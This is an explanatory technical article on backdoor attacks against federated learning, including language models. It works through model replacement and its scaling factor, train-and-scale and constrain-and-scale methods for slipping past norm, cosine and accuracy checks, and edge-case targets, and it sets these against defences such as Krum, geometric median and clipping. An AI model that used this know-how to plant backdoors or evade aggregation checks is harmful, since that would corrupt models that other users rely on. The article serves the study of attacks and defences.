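# Edge-case data and projected gradient descent in federated backdoor attacks

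## Federated averaging, backdoors and what the server can check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages make good training data but are often too private to upload. Each phone (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model, and a central server averages these changes. Its uses include next-word prediction in Google's keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*).

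The server never sees the training data, which protects privacy but also leaves room for attack. It cannot confirm that every phone is trustworthy, and a compromised phone can send back whatever its controller likes. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, which makes a model that otherwise works normally respond wrongly to chosen inputs. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor attack that targets natural but rare inputs and uses a training method called projected gradient descent to keep the malicious model within a fixed distance of the current shared model.

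### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server holds the global model, written w, which is a long list of numbers (the model's parameters). It picks a small random set S of clients and sends them w. Client i holds n_i training examples. Starting from w, it runs a standard procedure, usually a few passes of stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each of which reduces the error on a batch of examples), and ends with its own model w_i. The difference w_i − w is the client's update. The server then computes

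w_next = w + Σ (n_i/n_S)(w_i − w),

where the sum runs over the selected clients and n_S is the number of examples they hold together. This is federated averaging.

Take a toy model with two parameters, w = (2, 1), and three selected clients:

| Client | Examples | Returned model | Update | Update norm | Weight n_i/n_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | (2.3, 1.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 300 | (1.9, 1.0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
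| C | 600 | (2.0, 1.2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The weighted updates add up to (0, 0.16), so the next global model is (2, 1.16). The update norm is the Euclidean length of the update. For client A, it is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.5. The norm measures how far a client moved the model, but not the direction. Client A moved the model furthest, but because its weight is one tenth, it shifts the global model by only 0.05. Averaging dilutes any single client's update, so an attacker has to compensate, for example by scaling up the malicious update before sending it (model replacement).

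Honest updates also differ from one another, because the data on one person's phone doesn't represent everybody's and some people type far more than others. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, clients with more data generally moved the model further. Averaging such different models can still work if they start from the same parameters, and in federated averaging all the selected clients start from the same w. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on 600 images each and averaged their parameters. The average had a lower error on the full training set than either classifier when both had started from the same random values, but it was a bad model when they had started from different ones.

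### Backdoors with and without a trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied backdoors in a simpler setting, where a customer pays someone else to train a neural network. A malicious trainer can return a network that scores well on the customer's test data but fails on inputs the trainer has chosen. Their street-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. The sticker is a trigger, which is something an attacker adds to an input to cause the wrong response.

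In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe semantic backdoors, which need no change to the input. The model mislabels unmodified inputs that share some feature, such as cars with a racing stripe, or completes a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose. They consider these backdoors strictly more powerful than those triggered by a pixel pattern, which require the attacker to interfere during training and then alter every image to be misread. An attacker who can alter those images hardly needs a backdoor, because an adversarial example (an input with small, deliberately computed changes) will fool an ordinary model anyway. A semantic backdoor can be triggered by ordinary users' unmodified inputs. In their example, an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign would, without a backdoor, have to visibly alter hundreds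 of billboards.

The line between backdoors that need a modified input and those that don't is a little blurred. If the trigger is a hat that only the attacker owns, the digital photograph is unmodified, but someone still has to wear the hat when the photograph is taken. The backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* are triggered by natural inputs that honest clients rarely hold, so they need no hat or sticker.

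### What the attacker controls, and how often

Wang and colleagues consider two levels of access. In a data-only attack, which the papers call "black-box", the attacker replaces the client's training data and then trains with the normal procedure and settings. With full control, or "white-box" access, the attacker can train in any way and return any model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues specify that this attacker controls the data, the learning rate, the number of passes and the weights of the returned model, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker still does not control the server's averaging rule or the training of honest clients. Older work on data poisoning instead assumed an attacker with a large share of the training data and no control over the training process.

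*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) classifies attackers more finely. Some attackers who only poison data choose that data before training begins, while others change it every round after reading the current global model, which requires more access to the device. The strongest attacker also violates the protocol that adds the updates together.

Because the server selects clients at random, an attacker cannot count on being selected, and researchers simulate this in two ways. In the fixed-frequency pattern, one attacker takes part every so many rounds. In the fixed-pool pattern, a set of clients is compromised from the start and each attacks only when the server selects it, so some rounds contain several attackers and most may contain none. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) matches the two patterns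 by the average number of attackers per round. Its test system has 3,383 clients and selects 30 per round. If 0.33% of the clients are malicious, about 11 of them, the matching frequency is one attack every ten rounds. If those 11 clients attacked only when selected at random, about 91 rounds in 100 would have no attacker, about nine would have one, and fewer than one would have two or more.

Sun and colleagues note that a realistic phone system might have ten million clients or more and select 100 to 1,000 of them per round. With ten million clients, an attacker would need between 1,000 and 10,000 compromised phones to be selected about once every ten rounds. Both they and Wang and colleagues test attacks at this frequency, which is therefore a generous assumption about the attacker's resources. An attacker with a single phone is closer to the single-shot case, in which the attacker sends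 one malicious update in one round, than to a repeated attack.

### Success and stealth

Two percentages measure an attack's success. Backdoor accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues call the attack success rate, is the share of target inputs to which the global model gives the attacker's label. Main-task accuracy is the same model's ordinary test accuracy. The attacker wants both to be high, and wants backdoor accuracy to stay high after the last malicious update, since later honest training may gradually remove the backdoor. How long the backdoor must last depends on how success is defined. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for even one round. They compare the backdoor to a software vulnerability, which is dangerous even if it works only sometimes and is later patched.

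"Stealth" has several meanings in this literature, and an attack can have one kind without the others:

- The update norm is small, so a check on length finds nothing odd.
- The server's rule accepts the update, whatever that rule compares.
- Main-task accuracy does not fall, so nobody who tests the global model in the usual way has cause for suspicion.

Suppose four honest clients each send an update of 2 in a one-parameter model and the attacker sends −2. All five updates have the same norm, but a rule that compares them with each other would still single out the attacker's. Main-task accuracy measures the averaged model, so it doesn't show which client sent which update. It also misses the backdoor completely if the test set doesn't contain the target inputs.

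### Secure aggregation

The server can check individual updates only if it can read them, and in some systems it cannot. An update can reveal private data. In a common kind of language model, for example, certain parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of the update show which words the user recently typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, start from the observation that federated averaging needs only the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the example counts, not the individual updates.

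Their protocol hides each client's numbers behind random masks that cancel in the sum. Say clients A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B agree on the random number 40, A and C on 70, B and C on 25. The first of each pair adds the shared number and the second subtracts it. A sends 3 + 40 + 70, which wraps to 13. B sends 5 − 40 + 25, which wraps to 90, and C sends 9 − 70 − 25, which wraps to 14. Each message on its own looks random to the server, but the three add up to 117, which wraps to 17, the true total.

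When a client drops out mid-round, its partners' masks are left uncancelled. Each client therefore splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and distributes them in advance, so that enough surviving clients can rebuild a missing client's masks. But a dishonest server could then falsely declare a client missing and unmask the message it had sent. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask to its message, and the other clients will help the server remove either mask but not both. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

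Secure aggregation protects clients from the server, but it assumes that all clients follow the protocol and does not protect the model from them. This helps an attacker because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, the server can neither spot an anomalous update nor trace it to its sender. Wang and colleagues argue that turning secure aggregation off is not a complete solution, because closely inspecting individual updates raises the privacy problem again.

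### Five defences

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious participant who knows the other updates can make any fixed weighted sum, including a plain average, equal any vector they choose. Wang and colleagues tested their attack against five rules that replace or repair plain averaging. To compare these rules, suppose five clients with equal weight send one-parameter updates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20. The plain average is 6.2, which is larger than four of the five updates.

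In **norm clipping**, the server sets a threshold M and divides each update Δ by max(1, ‖Δ‖/M), where ‖Δ‖ is the update's norm. Updates shorter than M pass unchanged, and longer ones keep their direction but shrink to length M. Sun and colleagues started from a stricter rule that discards updates longer than M, but an attacker who knows M will stay within it, so both rules have the same effect against that attacker.

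Krum selects one update as the new aggregate and discards the rest. Let n be the number of updates and f the number of malicious ones the server wants to withstand, with 2f + 2 < n. The server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. In the toy case with updates 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 and f = 1, each score uses two neighbours. The update 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and is selected, while 20 scores 225 + 289 = 514.

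**Multi-Krum.** The server computes the same scores as in Krum and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues use m = n − f. Practitioners preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for years before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it was robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

Robustness in such a proof means that the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest clients' average is at most κ times the honest clients' variance (their mean squared distance from that average). For ten clients, one of them malicious, the bounds that Bareilles and colleagues derive put κ at no more than about 6.6 for Krum and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 9. An attacker therefore has more room when honest clients disagree more, and in federated learning they disagree a good deal. Closeness to the honest average also doesn't rule out a backdoor. Bagdasaryan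 and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2018, that this family of rules aims to make training converge, which is not the same as keeping the model's behaviour intact. They added that the proof for Krum assumes that all honest clients' data come from one distribution.

In **geometric-median aggregation (RFA)**, the server looks for the point z that minimises Σ α_i‖z − w_i‖, the weighted sum of distances to the returned models, where α_i is client i's share of the data. Because the distances are not squared, a distant model has no more pull on z than a near one, and the result stays bounded as long as malicious clients hold less than half the weight. Pillutla and colleagues compute z by repeated averaging. In each pass, a client's weight is α_i divided by its distance from the current estimate, so outliers count for less and less. Each pass is a weighted average that the masks in secure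 aggregation can protect, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues had written that median rules were incompatible with secure aggregation. The procedure needs about three times as much communication as federated averaging, and it works only if clients report their distances honestly.

**Weak differential privacy.** *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) added user-level differential privacy to federated averaging by clipping the updates and then adding Gaussian noise. User-level differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one user's data can affect the trained model. The weak version uses the same steps with far less noise, which is enough to disturb a backdoor in experiments but too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Wang and colleagues add the noise to the global model after averaging.

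| Rule | Result for updates 1, 2, 3, 5, 20 | If the server receives only sums |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.2 | Works |
| Norm clipping, M = 4 | 2.8 | Each client must prove that its update is short enough; efficient proofs were still a research problem in 2019 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 2 | Does not work directly: it needs distances between single updates |
| Multi-Krum, f = 1, m = 4 | 2.75 | As for Krum |
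| Geometric median (RFA) | 3 | Works through repeated sums, with honest reporting of distances |
| Weak differential privacy, M = 4 | 2.8 plus a small random number | The noise is no obstacle; the clipping needs the same proofs as above |

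## Model replacement: scaling one update until it takes over the average

The simplest backdoor attack is a data-only attack, which works well when one party trains the whole model but badly in federated learning. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried it on a classifier of clothing photographs trained by ten clients, all of whom took part in every round. They gave one client up to 1,000 copies of a single sandal photograph labelled as a sneaker, and the global model still did not learn the wrong label. Other researchers had needed only about 50 poisoned examples in centralised training.

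The main obstacle to a backdoor attack is that averaging dilutes the attacker's update. Honest training then removes much of what is left, because honest clients have no backdoor examples and their updates overwrite the weights that encode the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who only poisons data has to be selected often, and that even then the poisoning is very slow. It also gets harder as the server selects more clients per round. They proposed model replacement instead, in which the attacker multiplies its update by a factor chosen so that the full change survives the averaging.

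### Deriving the scaling factor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a version of federated averaging in which all clients have equal weight. Let N be the number of clients in the whole system, including those the server did not select, and let η be the server's learning rate, which controls how far the server moves the global model in each round. The new global model is

w_next = w + (η/N) Σ (w_i − w),

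where the sum runs over the selected clients. If η equals N divided by the number of selected clients, the server adopts the plain average of their models. With a smaller η it moves only part of the way there.

Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants it to become the next global model. Write w_a for the model the attacker sends and H for the sum of the honest updates in that round. The attacker needs

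X = w + (η/N)[(w_a − w) + H],

and solving for the malicious update gives

w_a − w = (N/η)(X − w) − H.

The attacker doesn't know H, because the honest clients are training at the same time. If the honest updates roughly cancel, H is close to zero and the attacker can ignore it:

w_a = w + γ(X − w), with γ = N/η.

The attacker multiplies the difference between the backdoored model and the global model by γ and sends the result. The server's averaging then divides it by γ. Substituting w_a into the server's formula gives a new global model of X + (η/N)H. This is the backdoored model plus the step that the honest clients would have caused anyway, which remains because the attacker ignored H.

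In the earlier toy example with three clients, the global model was (2, 1), and client A had a weight of one tenth and an update of (0.3, 0.4). If A is malicious and wants the next global model to be (2.3, 1.4), it multiplies its update by ten and sends (3, 4). The honest clients contribute (−0.03, 0.12) after weighting, so the next global model is (2.27, 1.52), close to A's target. But A's update now has a norm of 5, while the honest clients' updates have norms of 0.1 and 0.2.

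The correct scaling factor depends on how the server averages updates, which varies between papers. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these attacks and defences, notes that equal weights stop a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. Its formula divides by the number of selected clients, K, rather than the total number of clients, N.

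| Source | Weights | Factor for full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Equal, sum divided by all N clients | N/η |
| Dao and colleagues | Equal, sum divided by the K selected clients | K/η |
| Wang and colleagues | By number of examples, no server learning rate | n_S/n_i |
| Sun and colleagues | By number of examples, with a server learning rate | n_S/(η n_i) |

If a server selects ten of its 100 clients, a learning rate of 1 in the first convention corresponds to 0.1 in the second, and the scaling factor is 100 in both.

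### When the approximation holds

H can be small even when individual honest updates are large, as long as they cancel. Early in training, the updates add up to a large shared step because all clients are learning the same common patterns, such as frequent words or basic shapes. Later, the updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. The global model soon forgot backdoors injected in the very early rounds, but tended to keep those injected after round 1,000 for a long time. They conclude that model replacement works in any round but works better near convergence. Bhagoji and colleagues call it ineffective before the model has converged. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of success, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues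 count a single round of high backdoor accuracy as success.

In practice the condition may not constrain an attacker much, because deployed models often continue training after they converge and an attacker can wait until then. Later experiments generally give the attacker this advantage. Dao and colleagues, for example, start their attacks only after convergence.

In their own, closely related attack, Bhagoji and colleagues tried estimating H instead of ignoring it. They assumed that the honest clients' combined update would be the same as when the attacker last took part. Subtracting this estimate from the finished malicious update, as the exact formula suggests, made the attack less successful and interfered with the training of the global model. The attack worked better when the malicious training started from where the honest clients were expected to move the model. This raised the global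 model's confidence in the wrong label at the second time step from 63% to 82%. The benefit was limited to the early steps, because the attack without an estimate had reached 99% by the fourth.

The attacker also needs a value for γ. Zhang and colleagues point out that clients usually know neither the number of participants nor the server's learning rate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest increasing γ every round and measuring backdoor accuracy, but this requires the server to select the attacker repeatedly, so an attacker who controls one phone and is selected only once has to guess γ.

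A rough estimate of the scaling factor may be enough. In the word-prediction task, where full replacement needed a factor of 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues still found high backdoor accuracy with smaller factors, and much larger ones did not ruin the global model's main-task accuracy. The derivation helps explain why smaller factors can work. If the attacker uses 80% of the full factor, the global model moves 80% of the way from w to X, and the backdoor may already work there. Later papers have used much smaller factors. The scaling attack in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) uses 5, and *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) uses 3. These are partial replacements, so their results are not tests of the full attack.

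### The image and word-prediction experiments

For image classification, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of whom the server selected ten per round. The model was a ResNet18, a standard image network, with 2.7 million parameters. The attacker wanted it to label certain cars as birds: green cars (only 30 images in CIFAR-10), cars with racing stripes (21), or cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). The researchers kept all of these images out of the honest clients' data.

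The attacker trained on batches of 64 images, 20 of them backdoor images and the rest ordinary, so that the model would learn the backdoor without forgetting the main task. The attacker also made more passes over the data than honest clients did, at a lower learning rate. Since the server's learning rate was 1, the scaling factor was 100, even though only ten clients took part in each round.

To measure backdoor accuracy, the researchers held back three photographs for each backdoor and made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. High accuracy therefore means that the backdoor works on altered views of three new photographs, which is weaker evidence that it works on green cars in general.

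The word-prediction task was closer to a real use of federated learning. Its clients were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and the server selected 100 users per round. The model had 10 million parameters. The attacker wanted it to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, for example to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The attacker added the full sentence to the end of ordinary text and trained the model only on the last word, which left its other predictions largely unchanged. Full replacement required a scaling factor of about 104 (the number of clients divided by the server's learning rate of 800), and the researchers used 100.

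In both tasks, one malicious update in a single round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, with no visible loss of main-task accuracy. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually, at a rate that depended on the backdoor. Data poisoning failed completely in the same single-shot test. A single update could also carry ten word-prediction backdoors at once. Each reached at least 90% accuracy, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

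Model replacement also worked for a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to keep the model from classifying almost every image as a bird. With data poisoning, this backdoor's accuracy stayed at 10%, the level expected by chance with ten classes.

The researchers also compared the two methods in repeated attacks, averaging backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling one of the 100 clients (1%) did as well with model replacement as an attacker controlling 20 (20%) did with data poisoning. The single client is selected about once every ten rounds, while the 20 clients together supply two poisoned updates per round on average.

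For word prediction, the paper's introduction states that model replacement needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 400. The results section gives these numbers as 0.01% and 2.5% of clients. Of the 83,293 users, 0.01% is about 8, but 2.5% is about 2,080, not 400. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or about 250 times as many clients, depending on which figure is right. A backdoor accuracy of 50% is high for this task, on which ordinary word prediction reaches at most about 20%.

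With 8 attackers among 83,293 clients and 100 clients selected per round, the server would pick an attacker only about once in 100 rounds. The average over those rounds depends heavily on when that injection happens and how long its effect lasts. Data poisoning needs a steady supply of malicious updates, which explains much of the difference in the number of clients.

Some later results are less favourable to replacement. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), several attackers each attacked once, ten rounds apart, using a scaling factor of 100 and their own backdoor. Each backdoor reached nearly 100% success in its own round but fell to almost zero by the next attacker's turn. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, the attacks also left main-task accuracy low.

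Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, found that scaling malicious updates by factors of 5 and 10 raised backdoor accuracy only slightly and reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. However, half the clients in each round of their main experiments were malicious. If that was also true when they tested scaling, averaging would have diluted the malicious updates very little, so the result is only weak evidence that scaling fails for a lone attacker.

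### The cost in length

Scaling multiplies the update norm by γ. If γ is 100, the attacker can match the norm of an honest update only if the backdoored model X is 100 times closer to w than a typical honest model is. Otherwise the malicious update has a conspicuously large norm, and any rule that measures norms can reject or shrink it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the norm of the scaled update for the "delicious" backdoor. With a scaling factor of 80, the norm was 53.3, so the backdoored model was only about 0.67 away from the global model before scaling. A server that clipped updates to a norm of 15 would shrink this one to 28% of its size. Other choices of words gave norms between about 27 and 90. The attacker can reduce the distance by training with a lower learning rate, but this can make the backdoor easier for honest training to remove. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy dropped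 after the attack before rising again. They attribute the drop partly to the low learning rate, which they say produced a backdoored model so close to the original global model that most of the models around it had no backdoor, and honest training soon moved the global model to one of those.

A server can also detect a scaled model by its accuracy. The attacker sends w + γ(X − w), which lies far beyond X and may perform badly on the main task even if X performs well. Bhagoji and colleagues found that a server could detect their scaled updates this way because the submitted model's accuracy was never within 10 percentage points of the global model's.

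But their clients all had similar data. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues looked at clients with very different mixtures of images, 28 out of 100 participants submitted a model with only 10% accuracy at least once, when the global model had 91%. A server that rejected such models would also lose many honest contributions. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from inspecting individual models.

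### Scaling only up to the limit

Bagdasaryan and colleagues nevertheless designed two methods for an attacker who does face inspection. If the server checks only the update norm, the attacker can use **train-and-scale**. The attacker trains X without any restriction and then chooses the factor so that the update is exactly as long as the server allows. If M is the longest permitted update,

γ = M/‖X − w‖.

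The "delicious" model is 0.67 away from w, so a limit of 15 allows a scaling factor of about 22. If full replacement needs a factor of 100, the global model would move a little over a fifth of the way towards X. The attack is weaker, but the update passes the check.

Several compromised clients can make up the difference by each sending an update of length M in the same direction, which gives z clients a combined length of zM. The attacker then loses the advantage of needing only one client in one round. In one word-prediction test, 5 malicious clients out of 100 reached 50% backdoor accuracy this way while their updates looked normal in length.

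Train-and-scale requires the attacker to know M. In differentially private training, the server sends the clipping threshold to every client, so the attacker already has it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this case with 1,000 clients per round and found that the attack remained effective if at least 50 (5%) were malicious. Lower thresholds and more noise could stop it, but they also made the global model considerably worse at its main task.

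If the server keeps M secret, the attacker can estimate it by sending longer and longer updates from one compromised client until the server bans that client. Alternatively, the attacker can train several ordinary models on difficult text and measure how far they move. The server has to accept most honest clients, so M probably lies near the top of the honest range. In the word-prediction task, only the longest 5% of honest updates exceeded an estimate of this kind.

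### Adding a penalty for looking abnormal

Checks on direction or other properties need a different approach, because changing the length alone won't get past them. In **constrain-and-scale**, the attacker includes the server's check in the training objective:

L_model = α L_class + (1 − α) L_ano.

L_class measures errors on the attacker's mixture of ordinary and backdoor data, so minimising it trains the model on both tasks. L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server. It could be the distance between the submitted model and w, or 1 minus their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match. The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and lower values give more importance to looking normal. Training starts from w and stops early once the error on the backdoor data is low enough. The attacker then scales the update by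 γ as before.

The method assumes the attacker knows which check the server uses. Against simple checks on length, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that train-and-scale worked better, because unrestricted training strengthens the weights that matter most to the backdoor. Against a cosine check, constrain-and-scale gave higher backdoor accuracy at the same similarity to the global model.

Bhagoji and colleagues developed a similar penalty, but measured distance from the honest clients' average update in the previous round instead of from w. They also scaled only the part of the update that came from the backdoor objective. With the penalty, their malicious model passed a 10-point accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. It passed in almost every round when they alternated between the two aims, taking ten training steps for stealth after each step for the backdoor.

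The penalty can weaken the backdoor. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* tested a constrained-loss attack on CIFAR-10 with three settings of the trade-off, against FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. From the first setting to the last, the share of malicious updates that FLAME accepted rose from 66% to 85%, but backdoor accuracy fell from 94% to 4%. With plain averaging, backdoor accuracy fell from 93% to 4%, so the penalty alone had removed the backdoor at the last setting. Multi-Krum accepted none of the malicious updates at any setting.

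A penalty also doesn't guarantee any particular distance. The attacker chooses α, trains, and only then learns how far X has moved from w. Zhang and colleagues list the many settings that need tuning as one of the weaknesses of model replacement. But the penalty can be useful even without the scaling. *MARS* (2025), a paper on a later defence, describes attacks that use such a term to find a backdoored model near the previous global model. These attacks work well without scaling up the update, and limits on the update norm don't affect them.

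## Rare inputs as backdoor targets

Scaling a malicious update makes it conspicuously long, and a penalty that keeps it short can remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues instead looked for backdoors that honest training would not overwrite, so that an attacker could plant them with updates of ordinary length, or even by changing only the training data. They targeted inputs that honest clients rarely or never have, such as photographs of one airline's aircraft.

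Rare inputs seldom turn up, so a backdoor that targets them seldom does anything. Wang and colleagues accept this drawback and are concerned with harm to small groups of users, such as people whose handwriting is unusual in the country that supplied most of the data. Rarity also makes the backdoor harder to detect, because ordinary test accuracy hardly changes.

### The definition and the density check

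The formal definition starts from P_X, the probability distribution of the inputs. A set of labelled examples (x_i, y_i) is a p-edge-case example set if

P_X(x_i) ≤ p for every example in the set,

where p is small but greater than zero. The labels y_i can be anything, so the attacker is free to choose wrong ones. Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0, which would mean inputs from outside the distribution altogether, because earlier work had found such inputs easier to detect than rare ones.

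Nobody knows P_X for photographs or tweets, so the attacker has to estimate how rare a candidate is. Wang and colleagues propose running ordinary examples through a trained network and recording the outputs of a late layer, which reduces each input to a fairly short list of numbers. The attacker then fits a Gaussian mixture to these lists, describing them as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, with as many clusters as there are classes. The fitted mixture gives a probability density for any new input, and the attacker drops candidates whose density is too high. A malicious client can do this because the server sends it a trained model and its device holds ordinary data.

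Suppose the late layer produced a single number, and ordinary images formed two equally large clusters centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A candidate at 0.5 would have a log density of about −1.7, and one at 5 about −13.4. The candidate at 5 is far rarer by this measure, but the network would still assign it to one of the two classes.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the check on MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, and ARDIS, a collection of digits from 15,000 Swedish church records written by different priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The MNIST test images had much higher log densities than the ARDIS images, so Wang and colleagues concluded that ARDIS could safely serve as edge-case data for a digit classifier. It isn't quite clear which layer they used, because an earlier version of their paper specifies the penultimate layer and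 the conference version specifies the last. This could matter because the last layer of a classifier normally holds only one score per class, and an oddly written 7 that the network recognises with confidence might look ordinary there.

### The five targets

Wang and colleagues did not use the density check to find their targets. They assembled all five sets by hand:

| Main task | Clients (selected per round) | Target inputs | Attacker's label | Target examples |
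|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines aircraft | "truck" | 784 for training, 196 for testing |
| EMNIST handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from ARDIS | "1" | 66 for training, drawn from 660 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | One of the 1,000 classes, drawn at random | 268 for training, 132 for testing |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 (10) | Positive tweets that name the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" | 200 for training, 120 for testing |
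| Next-word prediction on Reddit posts | 80,000 (100) | Openings of sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative, such as "rude" | The chosen sentence 100 times |

The aircraft set began as 245 photographs from Google Images. Wang and colleagues shrank them to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels, put 196 in the training set and 49 in the test set, and added copies of each rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The test of backdoor accuracy therefore uses only 49 different photographs and their rotated copies. Three quarters of the images show an aircraft turned sideways or upside down, which makes them less clearly natural inputs.

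Two of the reported dataset sizes are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report downloading 167 photographs of Cretan costumes but divide them into sets of 67 and 33, which total 100. They also report measuring backdoor accuracy for the digits on the 1,000 images of the ARDIS test set, but that set covers all ten digits. Only 660 of the 6,600 ARDIS training images are 7s, so the test set probably contains about 100 of them. If so, either the backdoor test was much smaller than reported or it included digits that the attacker had not targeted.

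The Reddit test is different because Wang and colleagues evaluated the model on the same data that the attacker had trained on. High backdoor accuracy there shows that the model has memorised one sentence, which may be all the attacker wants. It does not show whether the model would also produce other rude sentences about Athens.

### Why honest training leaves a rare backdoor alone

An honest client's training reduces the model's errors on that client's own examples. If those examples include a correctly labeled picture of a Southwest aircraft, training makes the model more likely to classify it as an airplane and less likely to classify it as a truck, which directly undoes the attacker's work. If no selected client has such a picture, honest training can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other inputs.

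In the Reddit word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. A client's training changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. If hardly any other clients use the words in the attacker's sentence, those words' embeddings barely change after the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give this as the reason their word-prediction backdoors, unlike those on CIFAR-10, did not lose accuracy soon after the attack.

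They also measured how word frequency affects the size of the malicious update. They varied the last word of the trigger "pasta from Astoria is" and the target word "delicious", and recorded the update norm needed for high backdoor accuracy, with a scaling factor of 80 throughout:

| Last word of the trigger | Occurrences on Reddit | Target word | Occurrences on Reddit | Update norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
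| is | 8.6 million | delicious | 11,000 | 53.3 |
| looks | 250,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 45.7 |
| tastes | 11,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 26.7 |
| is | 8.6 million | amazing | 1.1 million | 37.3 |
| is | 8.6 million | palatable | 1,000 | 89.5 |

Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" halved the update's norm. Under the norm limit of 15 from the earlier example, the attacker could then scale the update by about 45 instead of 22. A rarer target word had the opposite effect. "Palatable" needed an update with a much larger norm than "delicious" did, so the best backdoor of this kind pairs an unusual input with a common target word.

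Five word pairs are a small sample, and they differ in more than frequency. "Tastes" is rarer than "is", but "delicious" also naturally follows it, so the model may already have been closer to giving the attacker's answer before the attack.

The same pattern appeared in how long the backdoors lasted. They faded faster when the trigger began with a common phrase, such as "like driving", or when the target word was infrequent, such as "Jeep". A backdoor with both weaknesses still worked for more than 20 rounds after a single-shot attack. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better and lasted longer than the one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to the honest clients' data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite the backdoor, but they did not measure how close either group of cars was to that data.

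In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) later tested the idea more directly. They replaced the global model at round 3,000 to plant a backdoor that labels cars in front of a striped wall as birds. They then removed different classes of images from the data of the honest clients who trained afterwards. The backdoor lasted much longer when those clients had no other pictures of cars and faded sooner when they had no pictures of birds. Removing any other class made little difference.

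Their explanation is that the network represents a car in front of a striped wall much like any other car, so training on ordinary cars shifts its prediction back to "car". Training on pictures of birds helps the attacker by reinforcing the features that go with the target label. Honest clients can therefore erase a backdoor even if they have no target images. In Wang and colleagues' main test, no honest client has images of Southwest aircraft, but a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images show aircraft of some kind, and training on any of them weakens the backdoor to some degree.

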